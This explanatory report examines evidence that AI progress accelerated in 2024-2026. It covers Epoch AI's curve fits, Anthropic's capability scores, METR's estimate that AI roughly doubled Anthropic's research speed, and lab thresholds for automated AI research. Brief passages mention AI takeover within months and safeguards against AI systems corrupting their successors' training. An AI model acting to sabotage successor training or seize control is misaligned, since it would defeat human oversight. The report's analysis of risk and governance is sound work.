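Progress probably sped up around 2024. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) examined four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index built from WeirdML V2. In WeirdML V2, models get five attempts to submit working code and can't use external tools.

Almost any curve can fit past data if it is flexible enough, so Epoch AI judged curves by how well they predicted later AI models. It fitted each curve to the early models, measured the curve's prediction error on models from the next six months, then added one more data point and repeated the process. The eight candidates included a straight line, a line with one bend, separate lines for reasoning and other models, and several curves that keep getting steeper, including a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a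 finite date. Epoch AI also removed data points to check whether the ranking of the curves depended on them.

For three of the four measures, the single straight line predicted less accurately than curves that allowed progress to speed up. Separate lines for reasoning models and other models did best overall. Reasoning models started from a higher level and improved two to three times as fast. On WeirdML the single line predicted best, but Epoch AI had only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so it could easily have missed a change.

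On individual measures, several of the steepening curves predicted nearly as well as the separate lines. The data therefore support an acceleration but don't show whether it will lead to a steady new pace, as two straight lines imply, or a runaway one, as a hyperbola implies. The three measures on which progress sped up consist largely of programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers and developers have concentrated their reinforcement learning. Epoch AI warns that other abilities may not have improved as quickly.

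### Spring 2026: a jump or a faster trend?

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, two months after Claude Opus 4.6, and Claude Opus 4.7 nine days later. In the system card for Opus 4.7, the document that describes the model's test results, Anthropic fitted a line to the scores of its eight best models up to Opus 4.6. The line rose 13.6 points a year. Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above the line, about five months ahead of the trend, and Opus 4.7 scored 1.0 point above it, less than a month ahead.

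Anthropic had already tested Mythos Preview for a break in trend, using each of the three preceding models as a breakpoint. The ratio of the slope after the breakpoint to the slope before it ranged from 1.86 to 4.3. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* reports that the slope rises from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year with the breakpoint at Opus 4.5, and from 15.7 to 67.4 with the breakpoint at Opus 4.6. Moving the breakpoint from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 barely changes the slope before it but more than doubles the slope after it, because only one new model and two months of data follow Opus 4.6.

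A calculation shows why the range is so wide. The table assumes that Anthropic was exactly on the 13.6-point trend until the breakpoint, then rose in a straight line to Mythos Preview's score.

| Start of the faster trend | Later slope (points a year) | Slope ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months before Mythos Preview | 48.4 | 3.6 |
| 6 months before | 25.2 | 1.9 |
| 12 months before | 19.4 | 1.4 |

The evidence is the same in every row, so a headline claim that progress had become 3.6 times as fast would mostly reflect the choice of breakpoint.

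Todd considered four explanations for the jump. First, it might be a fluke or Anthropic catching up with its rivals. Second, Anthropic might have increased training compute by an unusual amount that it could not sustain. Third, models might have learned general skills that make long tasks much easier. Fourth, AI might have made the researchers so productive that the feedback loop had begun. Todd found the first two most plausible, partly because Mythos Preview cost about five times as much to use as earlier models, which suggests it is about five times as large.

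Some evidence suggests that Anthropic was catching up with the rest of the industry. Ramez Naam converted Anthropic's scores to Epoch AI's scale, and Mythos Preview fell roughly on the industry-wide trend. The conversion was rough, and it gave at least one older model a score that did not match the public figure. Still, a company that starts behind can improve faster than its own past trend without speeding up the industry's frontier.

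Opus 4.7 is better evidence for the effect of size. Anthropic released it at about the same time as Mythos Preview, and it was almost exactly on the old trend line. Mowshowitz, in *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, concluded that Mythos Preview was above the trend because it could make use of its extra size. If better research methods had been the main cause, Opus 4.7 should have benefited too. However, Opus 4.7 came too early to show whether Mythos Preview was speeding up Anthropic's research.

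Scores from later models can help distinguish a single jump from a faster trend. After a single jump, new models should stay about 5.8 points above the old trend line. If the slope had doubled, the gap should grow by another 3.4 points every three months. Opus 4.8 was still on the old line, and in July Claude Opus 5 became the first Opus model above it.

| Model | AECI score | 95% confidence interval |
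|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 161.3 | 157.3–165.4 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 162.1 | 158.0–167.3 |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 162.0 | 158.2–169.0 |

Anthropic did not interpret Opus 5 as a further change in slope but called the picture "not conclusive". It later placed Mythos 5.1 above the old trend line, roughly on the trend since Mythos Preview, and again saw no further acceleration. The three scores are nearly identical, which fits a single jump better than a doubled slope. Opus 5 is the main reason for doubt because it brought the Opus line up to the level of the Mythos models. Anthropic's August risk report also mentioned "early signs of potential acceleration".

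The confidence intervals are 8 to 11 points wide, equal to seven to ten months of progress on the old trend. If the errors in two models' scores are independent, the scores must differ by about 6.6 points more than the old trend predicts before an assessor can be reasonably sure that the pace has changed. An excess that large would take about six months to build up if the pace doubled, and nearly a year if it rose by 50%. The wait would be shorter if the two models shared some errors, because those would partly cancel out, or if the assessor had scores for more models.

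Converting the index into time horizons adds more uncertainty. When Epoch AI launched the ECI, five points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the time horizon. Mythos Preview scored about 8 points above Opus 4.6, which had a horizon of 12 hours, so at that rate its horizon would be about 36 hours. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* assumed fewer points per doubling and got 87 hours.

### How the comparison goes wrong

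With so few models, an assessor who tries several breakpoints will sometimes find a change by chance. If each test has a 5% risk of a false alarm, three independent tests have a combined risk of 14%. Tests on overlapping data are not independent, so their combined risk is lower, but it still exceeds 5%. The risk grows if the assessor picks the breakpoints after looking at the graph.

Anthropic used a good check against this by repeating its analysis for each earlier release with only the data available at the time, to see whether every new model had looked like a break in the trend when it came out. It also removed groups of benchmarks and models to see whether the ratio held up. An assessor could go further and publish the baseline, the breakpoint and the required slope ratio before the next model is released.

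Saturated benchmarks provide little information about ability because scores are near the maximum. In the example above, where a is 0.1, a rise from 50% to 51% means a gain of 0.4 points of ability. A rise from 98% to 99% means a gain of 7 points, or half a year of progress on Anthropic's old trend. A few wrong answer keys could create or hide a difference that large. Most of Anthropic's benchmarks were too easy for Mythos Preview, which is one reason its score was so uncertain.

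The mix of benchmarks matters even more, and Anthropic calls it the greatest uncertainty in its analysis. Developers train models on the kinds of task in popular benchmarks, so an index can rise faster than general ability. Anthropic uses the benchmarks it regularly tracks, but a company tends to track what it is trying to improve. The outside conversion to Epoch AI's scale doesn't remove this uncertainty, because it starts from the same scores.

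A single score also hides differences between skills. *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* estimates four abilities per model instead of one. Suppose four skills count equally, and one begins to improve three times as fast while the others continue at the same pace as before. The average then rises 1.5 times as fast. An assessor who sees only the average might report a moderate general acceleration, when only one skill had sped up. If that skill were coding, the change could still be enough to speed up AI research.

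Adding companies' revenues together can mislead in a similar way. Todd favours revenue as an indicator because customers' spending is hard to game. The combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic about tenfold, so combined growth sped up largely because Anthropic had become a larger part of the total.

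### Naam's objection and the unreleased models

In September 2026, after several months of nearly flat AECI scores, *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (Naam, 2026) argued that there were no signs of acceleration. Naam expects very rapid progress to continue, but estimates that the feedback loop would have to be five to ten times as strong to sustain itself. The figures from Cunningham and colleagues imply a factor of only about 1.7. Naam acknowledges that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that better data are needed.

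One reply is that outsiders see only the models that companies release. Anthropic's August risk report described two internal models that the company has no plans to release. METR's November estimate of a 1.9-fold acceleration also drew on internal evidence.

However, unreleased models distort the slope of the public trend only when the delay between finishing and releasing a model changes. If companies always release models three months after finishing them, the public trend is three months late but has the right slope. If the delay grows from two months to five over a year, the public sees nine months of progress in twelve, so a true doubling of the pace looks like a 1.5-fold increase, and a one-third increase looks like no increase. The reply to Naam is therefore strongest if companies have begun to hold back their best models for longer.

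The timing also weakens Naam's argument. A doubling that began in the summer would hardly have been visible in released models by September. Companies could help by reporting when they finished training each model, including the ones they don't release. For example, if Anthropic had finished Mythos Preview two months before announcing it, the model would have been about 8 points above the old line when it was finished, compared with 5.8 when it was announced.

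### Discoveries as a check outside benchmarks

If AI is becoming much more capable, people should be discovering things faster. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) looked for a speedup in public records up to August, treating January 2026 as a possible breakpoint. AI agents collected and analysed the data, and METR expects some mistakes to remain.

Reports of software security flaws rose sharply.

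| Software | Flaws reported in 2025 | Flaws reported in 2026 | Of these, marked as involving AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| cURL (data transfer) | 9 | 36 by 24 June | 15 |
| OpenSSL (encryption) | 6 | 39 by 5 August | At least 18 |
| Firefox (web browser) | 210 | 342 by 4 August | 37 |
| Microsoft products | 1,243 | 1,927 by 11 August | 26 |

The last column probably understates AI's role, since people don't always say how they found a flaw. But the number of discoveries depends on effort as well as ability. Companies have spent heavily on searching for flaws, and Anthropic alone offered up to $100 million worth of model use for finding and fixing them. The number of flaws that attackers are known to have exploited rose by only 10% in the first half of 2026, compared with 45% for all reported flaws. Attackers often exploit flaws months or years after they are discovered, so that gap may narrow.

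METR found a likely but hard-to-measure acceleration in mathematics. Monthly submissions of new combinatorics papers to the main preprint server roughly doubled between January and July, from 377 to 743, but submission counts are a poor measure of the papers' value. Lists of famous problems are a better test of value, though solutions are rare. Between 2019 and 2025, people solved just under two problems a year from a list of 100 by the mathematician Ben Green. Since the list was revised in December 2025, two problems and half of a third have been solved, and AI contributed to at least two of these three results. METR's data stop in August, when only one of the seven Millennium Prize problems had been solved. Two more have been solved since then, both with the help of AI, so the case for an acceleration in mathematics is now stronger.

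The results for algorithms are the most relevant to AI research, because a better training algorithm gets more out of the same compute. METR followed seven measures of algorithmic progress and found no clear acceleration in any of them. The chess program Stockfish has gained about 50 rating points a year on fixed hardware since 2013, and that rate has not changed recently. Gurobi, a commercial program for solving optimisation problems, became 13%, 8.6%, 13.1% and 0.6% faster in successive yearly releases. AI has set a record in a contest to train a small image-recognition model quickly, cutting the time by about 23%, but human contestants had made larger improvements before.

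METR finds this puzzling, because researchers reported in January that an AI system had improved on the best known results for all five optimisation problems they tried, at trivial cost. Secrecy may explain part of it. AI companies have good reason to hide better ways of training models, and Anthropic has limited how much its public models help with frontier AI development. But secrecy is a poor explanation for Stockfish, whose code is public and which no AI company needs to protect. Perhaps few people have spent much on using AI to improve it. An assessor could test this by giving each new generation of agents the same budget to improve several such programs, so that differences in the results reflect the agents' abilities rather than the amount spent.

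## Deciding how much of an acceleration AI caused

A steeper line on a capability index shows that progress has sped up, but not why. The developer might have trained its models with more compute, hired more researchers, bought better data or found a new training method. AI might also have made the developer's researchers faster. The cause matters for predicting what comes next. After a single large purchase of chips, progress should jump and then return to its old pace, whereas AI that speeds up research should speed it up further as the AI improves.

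Economists use growth accounting to estimate how much of a country's growth comes from better technology. They measure the growth in workers and machines, calculate how much of the growth in output it explains, and credit technology with the remainder. Assessors can apply the same procedure to an AI company.

### Subtracting the other causes

An input can explain a change in the pace of progress only if the input's growth rate has changed. If a company has always tripled its training compute each year and still does, training compute did not cause any acceleration in its progress. The assessor therefore compares each input with the level it would have reached on its old trend.

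Suppose a developer used to gain 15 index points a year, five from training compute and ten from better methods. It now gains 30. Training compute has stayed on its old trend and still adds five points, so better methods must be adding 25, 2.5 times as many as before. The research staff is 1.2 times as large as the old hiring trend predicts, and experiment compute is 1.5 times as large. With the Cobb-Douglas formula and a labour exponent of 0.55, the extra staff multiply research output by 1.11 and the extra compute multiplies it by 1.20. Together they explain a factor of 1.33 of the 2.5, which leaves a factor of 1.88 unexplained.

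These factors multiply, so the assessor compares their logarithms. Staff account for 11% of the increase in research output, compute for 20%, and the remainder for 69%.

The remainder includes the effects of better data, lucky discoveries and any error in the exponent, as well as AI's contribution. A separate estimate of labour uplift helps check how much of it AI caused. AI would have to make researchers 3.2 times as fast to produce the whole remaining factor of 1.88. If a trial finds that AI makes them only twice as fast, AI explains about 42% of the total increase, and more than a quarter has no known cause.

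Even with perfect data, AI's share of an acceleration can be calculated in several ways. Suppose AI alone would double the speed of progress, extra compute alone would multiply it by 1.5, and together they triple it. Removing AI would cut the speed from 3 to 1.5, which is 75% of the total gain. Adding AI alone would raise the speed from 1 to 2, which is 50% of the gain. Dividing the logarithm of AI's speedup by the logarithm of the total speedup (log 2 / log 3) gives 63%. An assessor who publishes a percentage should say how it was calculated.

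### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026, is the most thorough public attempt to determine how much of an acceleration AI caused at a real company. *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that the work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, who were inside the company between 12 August and 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. Mowshowitz quotes METR's fuller list, which includes measurements from pretraining and reinforcement learning, Anthropic's own analyses of how much AI speeds up its work, and forecasts for a future model. However, Lorica notes that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

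| What METR estimated | Result | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in AECI scores since October 2025, relative to March 2024–October 2025 | 1.9 times | 1.5–2.8 (95% confidence interval) |
| The same, under other analysis choices | – | 1.1–2.9 |
| The same, including all developers' models | 1.4 times | – |
| Overall judgement of Anthropic's acceleration | About 2 times | 1.3 or 3 would not surprise METR |
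| Part of the current acceleration due to AI | Perhaps 80% | "Substantially uncertain" |

The confidence interval covers only the scatter in one version of the analysis. The wider range shows how much the estimate depends on choices an analyst has to make. Its lower end, 1.1, would mean that progress had barely sped up. The overall judgement applies to well-specified tasks, which have clear goals and usually have answers that a program can check.

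Bot Mutiny reports two explanations METR gave for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier figures may understate how fast it used to improve, in which case its true acceleration is smaller than 1.9. Or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are, in which case the competitors' inflated scores may make the 1.4 misleading.

The estimate also depends on models that outsiders cannot use. Mowshowitz writes that someone who looked only at public models could argue for a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview and no other change in pace. The estimate was about 1.7 in the system card for one of Anthropic's Haiku models, and adding recent internal models raised it to about 1.9.

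Anthropic had privately reached a similar figure in the summer. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of the company's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the report's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The wording mattered because Anthropic has set a threshold at a doubling. The similarity between the figures only modestly supports METR's result, since both figures came from data that Anthropic produced.

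### What METR excluded

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, but it thinks other non-AI factors probably contributed when progress first sped up in late 2025. The 80% figure applies only to the current acceleration, not to everything Anthropic has gained since October 2025.

If the speed of progress has doubled and AI is responsible for 80% of the increase, the estimate of how much AI sped up progress depends slightly on what "responsible" means. If 80% of the increase would disappear without AI, the speed would fall from 2 to 1.2, so AI multiplied it by about 1.7. If AI alone would have produced 80% of the increase, it multiplied the speed by 1.8. Lifland and colleagues' figure of 1.7 is consistent with either reading. The more important uncertainty is whether 80% is right.

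METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help. Researchers described "signs of life" suggesting that it might soon. If METR is right, the present acceleration comes mostly from AI helping people, and the pace of progress may have doubled well before full automation. That would make it harder to dismiss an acceleration just because people still direct the work.

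Cotra notes that Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for crediting AI with the continuing acceleration. Readers have a percentage but cannot repeat the calculation behind it, so they can only test whether other causes are large enough to explain the acceleration instead.

### Could hiring explain it?

Some Anthropic researchers gave hiring much of the credit for the acceleration. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) counts two among the 11 researchers METR quoted. One called hiring the biggest factor, and the other called it one of the two biggest. A researcher identified as L favoured a non-AI factor that Anthropic redacted.

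Hiring is unlikely to be the main cause. In the example above, where progress doubles, a company relying on staff alone would need about 5.3 times as many researchers as its old hiring trend predicts. It would need even more once the extra time a larger team spends coordinating is included. But a staff 1.5 times as large as the trend predicts could explain about a quarter of the doubling, which is more than the 20% that METR leaves for all non-AI causes.

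### Compute for experiments

METR's statement covers only training compute, but researchers also use compute to test ideas. When researchers work faster, a company has a reason to buy more compute for experiments. Tadepalli calculates that if Anthropic expanded experiment compute in proportion to labour uplift, AI's share of the acceleration falls below half.

A simplified calculation gives a similar result. If labour's exponent is 0.55, and labour uplift and experiment compute rise by the same factor, labour explains 55% of the increase in research output. If METR's 80% includes the effect of that extra compute, labour's share is 55% of 80%, or 44%. Tadepalli says the conclusion does not depend on this particular formula. However, it does depend on the weight given to labour, since an exponent of 0.7 would give 56%.

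Tadepalli infers the expansion in compute from Anthropic's incentives. The company's published compute bill cannot confirm the expansion, because it also includes the cost of serving customers.

There is also some evidence that experiment compute has not grown in full proportion to labour uplift. If it had, researchers would have needed to become only two to three times as fast to double progress, compared with four to nine times in the first two steps of Cotra's calculation. Anthropic's staff informally report a roughly 12-fold uplift. Ideas getting harder to find would explain part of the gap, but probably not all. So either the staff greatly overestimate how much faster they have become, or experiment compute has grown much less than their uplift.

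A smaller expansion of experiment compute could still matter. In the same example, compute at 1.5 times its old trend accounts for 20% of the doubling, and compute at twice the trend accounts for 34%. If METR's 80% refers to AI's effect on labour alone, other causes can account for at most 20%, so experiment compute can be at most about 1.5 times its old trend, even if hiring was normal and nothing else contributed.

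The two sides may also be answering different questions. If Anthropic bought the extra compute because AI had made its researchers faster, then AI indirectly caused the acceleration that came from compute, and taking AI away would eventually remove that part as well as AI's direct contribution. Someone deciding whether to regulate compute needs to know the direct effects instead. Tadepalli concludes that the evidence favours rules restricting R&D compute, because they could slow progress even if companies kept using AI.

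### A jump and a faster trend together

dprkay redrew METR's chart of AECI scores to see which explanations fit. METR had rejected the idea that Mythos Preview was only a one-time jump. dprkay found that a jump followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one also matches the data quite well. On that reading, the lasting increase in speed is 63% instead of 90%, and the jump could have come from Mythos Preview's greater size.

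This does not necessarily contradict METR's finding about training compute. Suppose a company's training compute grows tenfold every two years over the long term. If the company trains several models below that trend and then one on it, capability will jump even though the long-term growth in compute has not sped up. dprkay suggests that Mythos Preview may have been on the trend while Opus 4.7 and 4.8 were well below it.

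Two of the internal models probably add little independent evidence. They share dates with public models and differ from them by only 1.6 to 1.7 points, so dprkay suspects that they are versions of the same underlying models. The Opus models have improved by about 35 points a year, compared with 27 to 29 for the Mythos models. dprkay thinks part of the faster improvement came from distillation, in which developers train a smaller model on the output of a larger one. Distillation can make the Opus trend steeper for a while without any general speed-up in research.

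dprkay nevertheless accepts that Anthropic is probably now improving about twice as fast as before, but thinks the figure was closer to 1.5 for much of 2026. A pace that rises through the year would fit AI as the cause better than a single jump would. The error bars are wide enough that the apparent pattern could also be noise.

### How METR could be wrong

METR says its estimate of the acceleration could be too low if automation is closer than it thinks, or too high if non-AI factors contributed more or Anthropic's earlier progress was unusually slow.

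The recent trend rises about 29 points a year on METR's chart, so a ratio of 1.9 implies about 15 points a year in the baseline period, before October 2025. If Anthropic's normal pace was 18 points a year, the acceleration is 1.6. The baseline may have been unusually slow because Anthropic had no reasoning model on the market for more than half of that period. It released its first, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025, while OpenAI had released one the previous September. However, people were already using AI to write code during the baseline period. If that had sped up Anthropic's research, comparing with the baseline understates AI's total effect.

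METR also warns that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated, which makes the newest models' scores less certain. The choice of tasks also matters, because AI may speed up progress on tasks with clear answers more than on messier work. METR says the link to broader capability is uncertain.

Anthropic could redact any non-public information, but METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether important findings depended on the missing material. METR used this right to publish a table of evidence it had seen but could not describe. Bot Mutiny lists key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. The estimates of algorithmic progress would be especially useful because they could show how much faster methods were improving before those methods reached finished models.

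Publishing the redacted evidence might not end the disagreement. METR writes that much of it had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations remained significantly uncertain. Mowshowitz thinks METR is implying that its private case is stronger than its public one. That may be true of the case for an acceleration, but outsiders cannot tell whether it is equally true of the case for the 80% figure.

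METR disclosed several facts about its independence:

- Anthropic did not pay for the work but supplied free tokens, which METR used mostly for data analysis.
- One team member had discussed a job with Anthropic, received an offer and declined it. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work.
- Criticising redactions could affect METR's future access to companies.
- Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided compute between capabilities and safety. METR had not reached a conclusion on this.

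The cancelled check is relevant to the cause of the acceleration as well as to Anthropic's commitment to safety. If Anthropic had moved compute from safety research to capabilities research, capabilities could have improved faster without AI's help. Nothing in METR's disclosure suggests that this happened, but the check could have helped rule it out.

According to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected to find substantial acceleration, which makes it less likely that the team's expectations biased its conclusion. Gaps in what Anthropic chose to show could still have skewed that conclusion.

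### How people reacted

Many forecasters drew large conclusions from the assessment. Cotra called it the most important update about AI risk in the last couple of years. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano now thinks AI could take over within six to twelve months and wants developers to pause until alignment and security are much better. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects superintelligence by 2030, though he cites AI's progress in mathematics as a major reason.

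Mowshowitz agrees that timelines should be shorter but worries that some people are overreacting by treating superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome. He puts the chance of AI that can take over AI research that year somewhat below 50%. He also asks why anyone needed METR to believe what Anthropic and OpenAI had already been saying, and whether forecasts should be so sensitive to a few points on a graph. METR did add an outside judgement by people who had seen the internal data, which the companies could not supply themselves. But forecasters who had already accepted the companies' statements had less reason to change their minds.

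Brinsa objects that the public received a conclusion without the evidence for it. This is a fair reason for readers to put less weight on the 80% figure. The objection applies less to the acceleration itself, since METR published an estimate based on AECI scores and others have redrawn the chart.

Davidson, who sees the gains from reinforcement learning as a sign of a stronger feedback loop, argues that a small AI contribution to the acceleration should not be reassuring. The less AI contributed, the more progress the same research effort must have produced, and the stronger the loop would be once AI takes over the research. But unusually large growth in staff or experiment compute could also explain the acceleration, without AI doing more or progress becoming easier. And if reinforcement learning provided a limited stock of easy gains, they may run out before full automation.

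### Data that would separate the explanations

The possible causes predict different things, so an assessor can test them against each other.

| Possible cause | What the data should show if it is the main one |
|---|---|
| AI makes researchers faster | Research slows when teams lose access to AI; the pace keeps rising as internal models improve |
| Larger training runs | The acceleration mostly disappears when models are compared at equal training compute |
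| More staff or experiment compute | These inputs are far above their old trends |
| One new training method | Removing the method eliminates most of the extra gain |
| An unusually slow baseline | The acceleration shrinks when the baseline is longer or includes other developers |

The easiest step would be for Anthropic to publish how far its research staff, experiment compute and training compute have moved from their earlier trends, which would directly test Tadepalli's objection. It could report only ratios, such as "experiment compute is 1.4 times its earlier trend". Anthropic said it redacted information that could accelerate competitors, but they would learn little about how to train a model from a ratio like this.

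A randomised experiment could isolate AI's effect on labour. METR has tried random assignment on a single task, comparing people who used two Claude models. Anthropic could extend this to real projects by giving half of its research teams a new internal model a month before the others, while keeping staff and compute budgets the same. If the early teams finished 40% more useful research that month, the new model would be the likely reason. Because teams share discoveries, the late group would benefit too, so the experiment would tend to understate the effect. It would also measure only the gain from one model to the next.

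Anthropic could also trace the gains back to particular methods. Its researchers could list the ten methods that contributed most to a new model, retrain smaller models leaving out one method at a time, and record how people and AI found each method. Suppose three methods account for most of the gain. AI deserves much of the credit if agents ran the hundreds of experiments that led to them, but not if researchers developed all three before they had capable agents. Researchers would still have to guess how much later they would have found each method without AI.

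Timing can help as well, but only if the assessor allows for delays. dprkay guesses that better pretraining methods take three to six months longer to show up in models than better methods for later training. If a model starts helping researchers in April, it might improve reinforcement learning results by summer but pretraining only in the autumn or winter. An acceleration that affected both in April would need another explanation.

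Finally, a second outside team could estimate AI's share of the acceleration from the same confidential evidence before seeing METR's answer. If it also arrived at about 80%, readers would have more reason to trust the figure. If it arrived at 40%, they would know that the same evidence can lead to either estimate.

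## Setting thresholds for action

METR concluded that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled and that AI was probably the main cause, though METR was quite uncertain about both. A company may act too late if it waits for a more exact answer, so it has to decide in advance how much acceleration would make it change course. A usable threshold has five parts: a defined quantity, a baseline, a rule for turning uncertain estimates into a yes or no, a person who decides, and a stated consequence. If one is missing, people can agree on every measurement and still argue about whether the company has crossed the threshold or what it must do next.

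### Davidson's warning signs

Davidson (2025), in *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress*, made an early proposal of this kind. It compares the speed of software progress, meaning all improvement in AI that does not come from more computing power, with the pace of 2020–2023. Davidson considers AI that could triple that pace extremely dangerous. A company that used to halve the compute needed for a given performance every 12 months would then halve it every four months, an eightfold efficiency gain in a year.

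A company should stop before it reaches that level, so Davidson suggests two warning signs. One is that the pace of software progress doubles, plausibly because of AI, with three years' worth of progress within 18 months. The long window makes a false alarm from a lucky streak less likely. If AI is very likely the cause, luck is less of a concern, and one year's worth of progress in six months is enough.

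The other warning sign is meant to catch a jump so sudden that the pace of progress triples soon after it doubles. The company gives each new model perhaps ten research tasks. The tasks must be easy enough that a model that fails most of them almost certainly could not triple the pace.

If either sign appears, the company should pause development unless it already has strong protections. These include security that can keep out a well-resourced state, safeguards against AI systems corrupting the training of their successors, and an outside body that approves high-stakes decisions. If progress doubles and nobody knows why, the company should still pause while it finds out.

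Brinsa reports that Anthropic's staff had no consensus in 2026 on how much of the speed-up came from AI. Davidson had expected people inside a company to find it fairly obvious whether AI was the cause, which now looks optimistic.

### What the developers count as a crossing

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July, gives two ways to meet the company's threshold for automated research. One is for its models to be able to replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five of theirs. The other is a "dramatic acceleration", which has two conditions:

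- Anthropic observes or expects overall capabilities to improve at twice the baseline rate. This must be double both the rate it would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three model generations.
- Automation of research is plausibly responsible for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to extra staff or compute, so that progress seems likely to accelerate further if the trend continues.

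Anthropic gives the example of a developer that normally triples both its training compute and its efficiency each year, so its effective compute grows ninefold. Twice that pace means 81-fold growth. If training compute still only triples, efficiency must grow 27-fold, which is three times as fast as before. In this example, Anthropic's threshold matches the level that Davidson considers dangerous. Davidson's warning sign, software progress at twice the normal pace, would appear when overall progress was only 1.5 times as fast. The match is inexact because the baselines differ, but how the thresholds compare depends heavily on whether they count training compute.

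The July version also excludes a case that earlier wording left unclear, in which AI only offsets a slowdown. If ideas became so hard to find that progress would halve without AI, and AI kept it at its old pace, AI would be doubling the speed of progress compared with what it would have been. Anthropic does not count this as a crossing because it sees no reason to expect further acceleration. A company could therefore automate much of its research and remain below the threshold.

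Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, currently co-founder Sam McCandlish, make the final judgement on each risk report. A report needs approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, only if its case for going ahead relies heavily on the risks that other developers already create.

Crossing the threshold does not oblige Anthropic to pause. It plans ambitious security research, complete logs of critical AI development, systematic tests of its models' alignment, and outside review of its risk reports. It promises to delay development only if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model, or if every competitor that will soon have one has strong protections and Anthropic's own are weaker. It says it may also pause in other cases.

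According to Semafor, Anthropic's earlier, stricter policy included a pledge to stop training at a given threshold unless it could be certain of safety, but the company dropped that pledge in February 2026. Anthropic argues that if careful developers stop alone, the least careful ones set the pace. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post giving its author's personal views on the change, points out that Anthropic could always revise its policy, so the old pledge was never as binding as it seemed.

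OpenAI and Google DeepMind have defined their thresholds differently. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 had a "High" level, at which AI helps each researcher as much as a very good mid-career engineer would, relative to a 2024 baseline. Its "Critical" level required either a superhuman research agent or a full generation of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 had one level for AI progress "substantially accelerating", for example to twice the 2020–2024 rate. Another covered AI that could do the work of any Google team focused on improving AI, at comparable cost. Both companies revise these documents, so later versions may differ.

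| Threshold for acceleration | What must speed up | Baseline | Size | Main consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson, warning sign | Software progress | 2020–2023 | 2 times | Pause unless protections are ready |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Overall capabilities | Expected and fastest sustained rates without much AI help | 2 times | More security, monitoring and outside review |
| OpenAI "Critical", April 2025 | A generation of model improvement | 2024 | 5 times | Halt until it has specified adequate safeguards |
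| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | AI progress | 2020–2024 | For example, 2 times | Stronger security |

A company whose progress had doubled could meet Anthropic's threshold but fall far short of OpenAI's "Critical" level. The agents that OpenAI's researchers now use probably exceed its "High" level, because they do several hours of work for every hour a person does.

### The dispute over Anthropic's threshold

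Anthropic's August risk report, which covered its models as of 15 July, put the acceleration below a factor of 2, although one leading indicator in the confidential version implied a factor of 1.97. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but called it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, adds that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed it.

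Anthropic warned in its share prospectus of 26 October that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. In an amended version on 2 November, it admitted that this had already happened and said that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Four days later, Cotra argued from METR's separate assessment that Anthropic had already crossed it.

On 10 November Anthropic amended the prospectus again to say that it had met the threshold. It said it based the decision on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. A day earlier, it had judged that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The two statements are compatible because the 10 November decision, as the forecasting company FutureSearch notes, concerns Anthropic as a whole and names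 no model.

The August dispute was over the difference between a factor of 1.97 and a factor of 2. If the baseline is 15 points a year on Anthropic's capability index, that difference is less than half a point a year. The confidence intervals for single models are 8 to 11 points wide. No test of finished models can detect a difference this small, so the answer depends on the rule for handling uncertainty.

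METR's main index-based estimate for the period up to October was 1.9, with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Three reasonable rules give different answers:

| Rule | Has progress doubled? |
|---|---|
| Act if the central estimate is at least 2 | No, because it is 1.9 |
| Act only if the whole interval is above 2 | No, because it starts at 1.5 |
| Act unless the whole interval is below 2 | Yes, because it ends at 2.8 |

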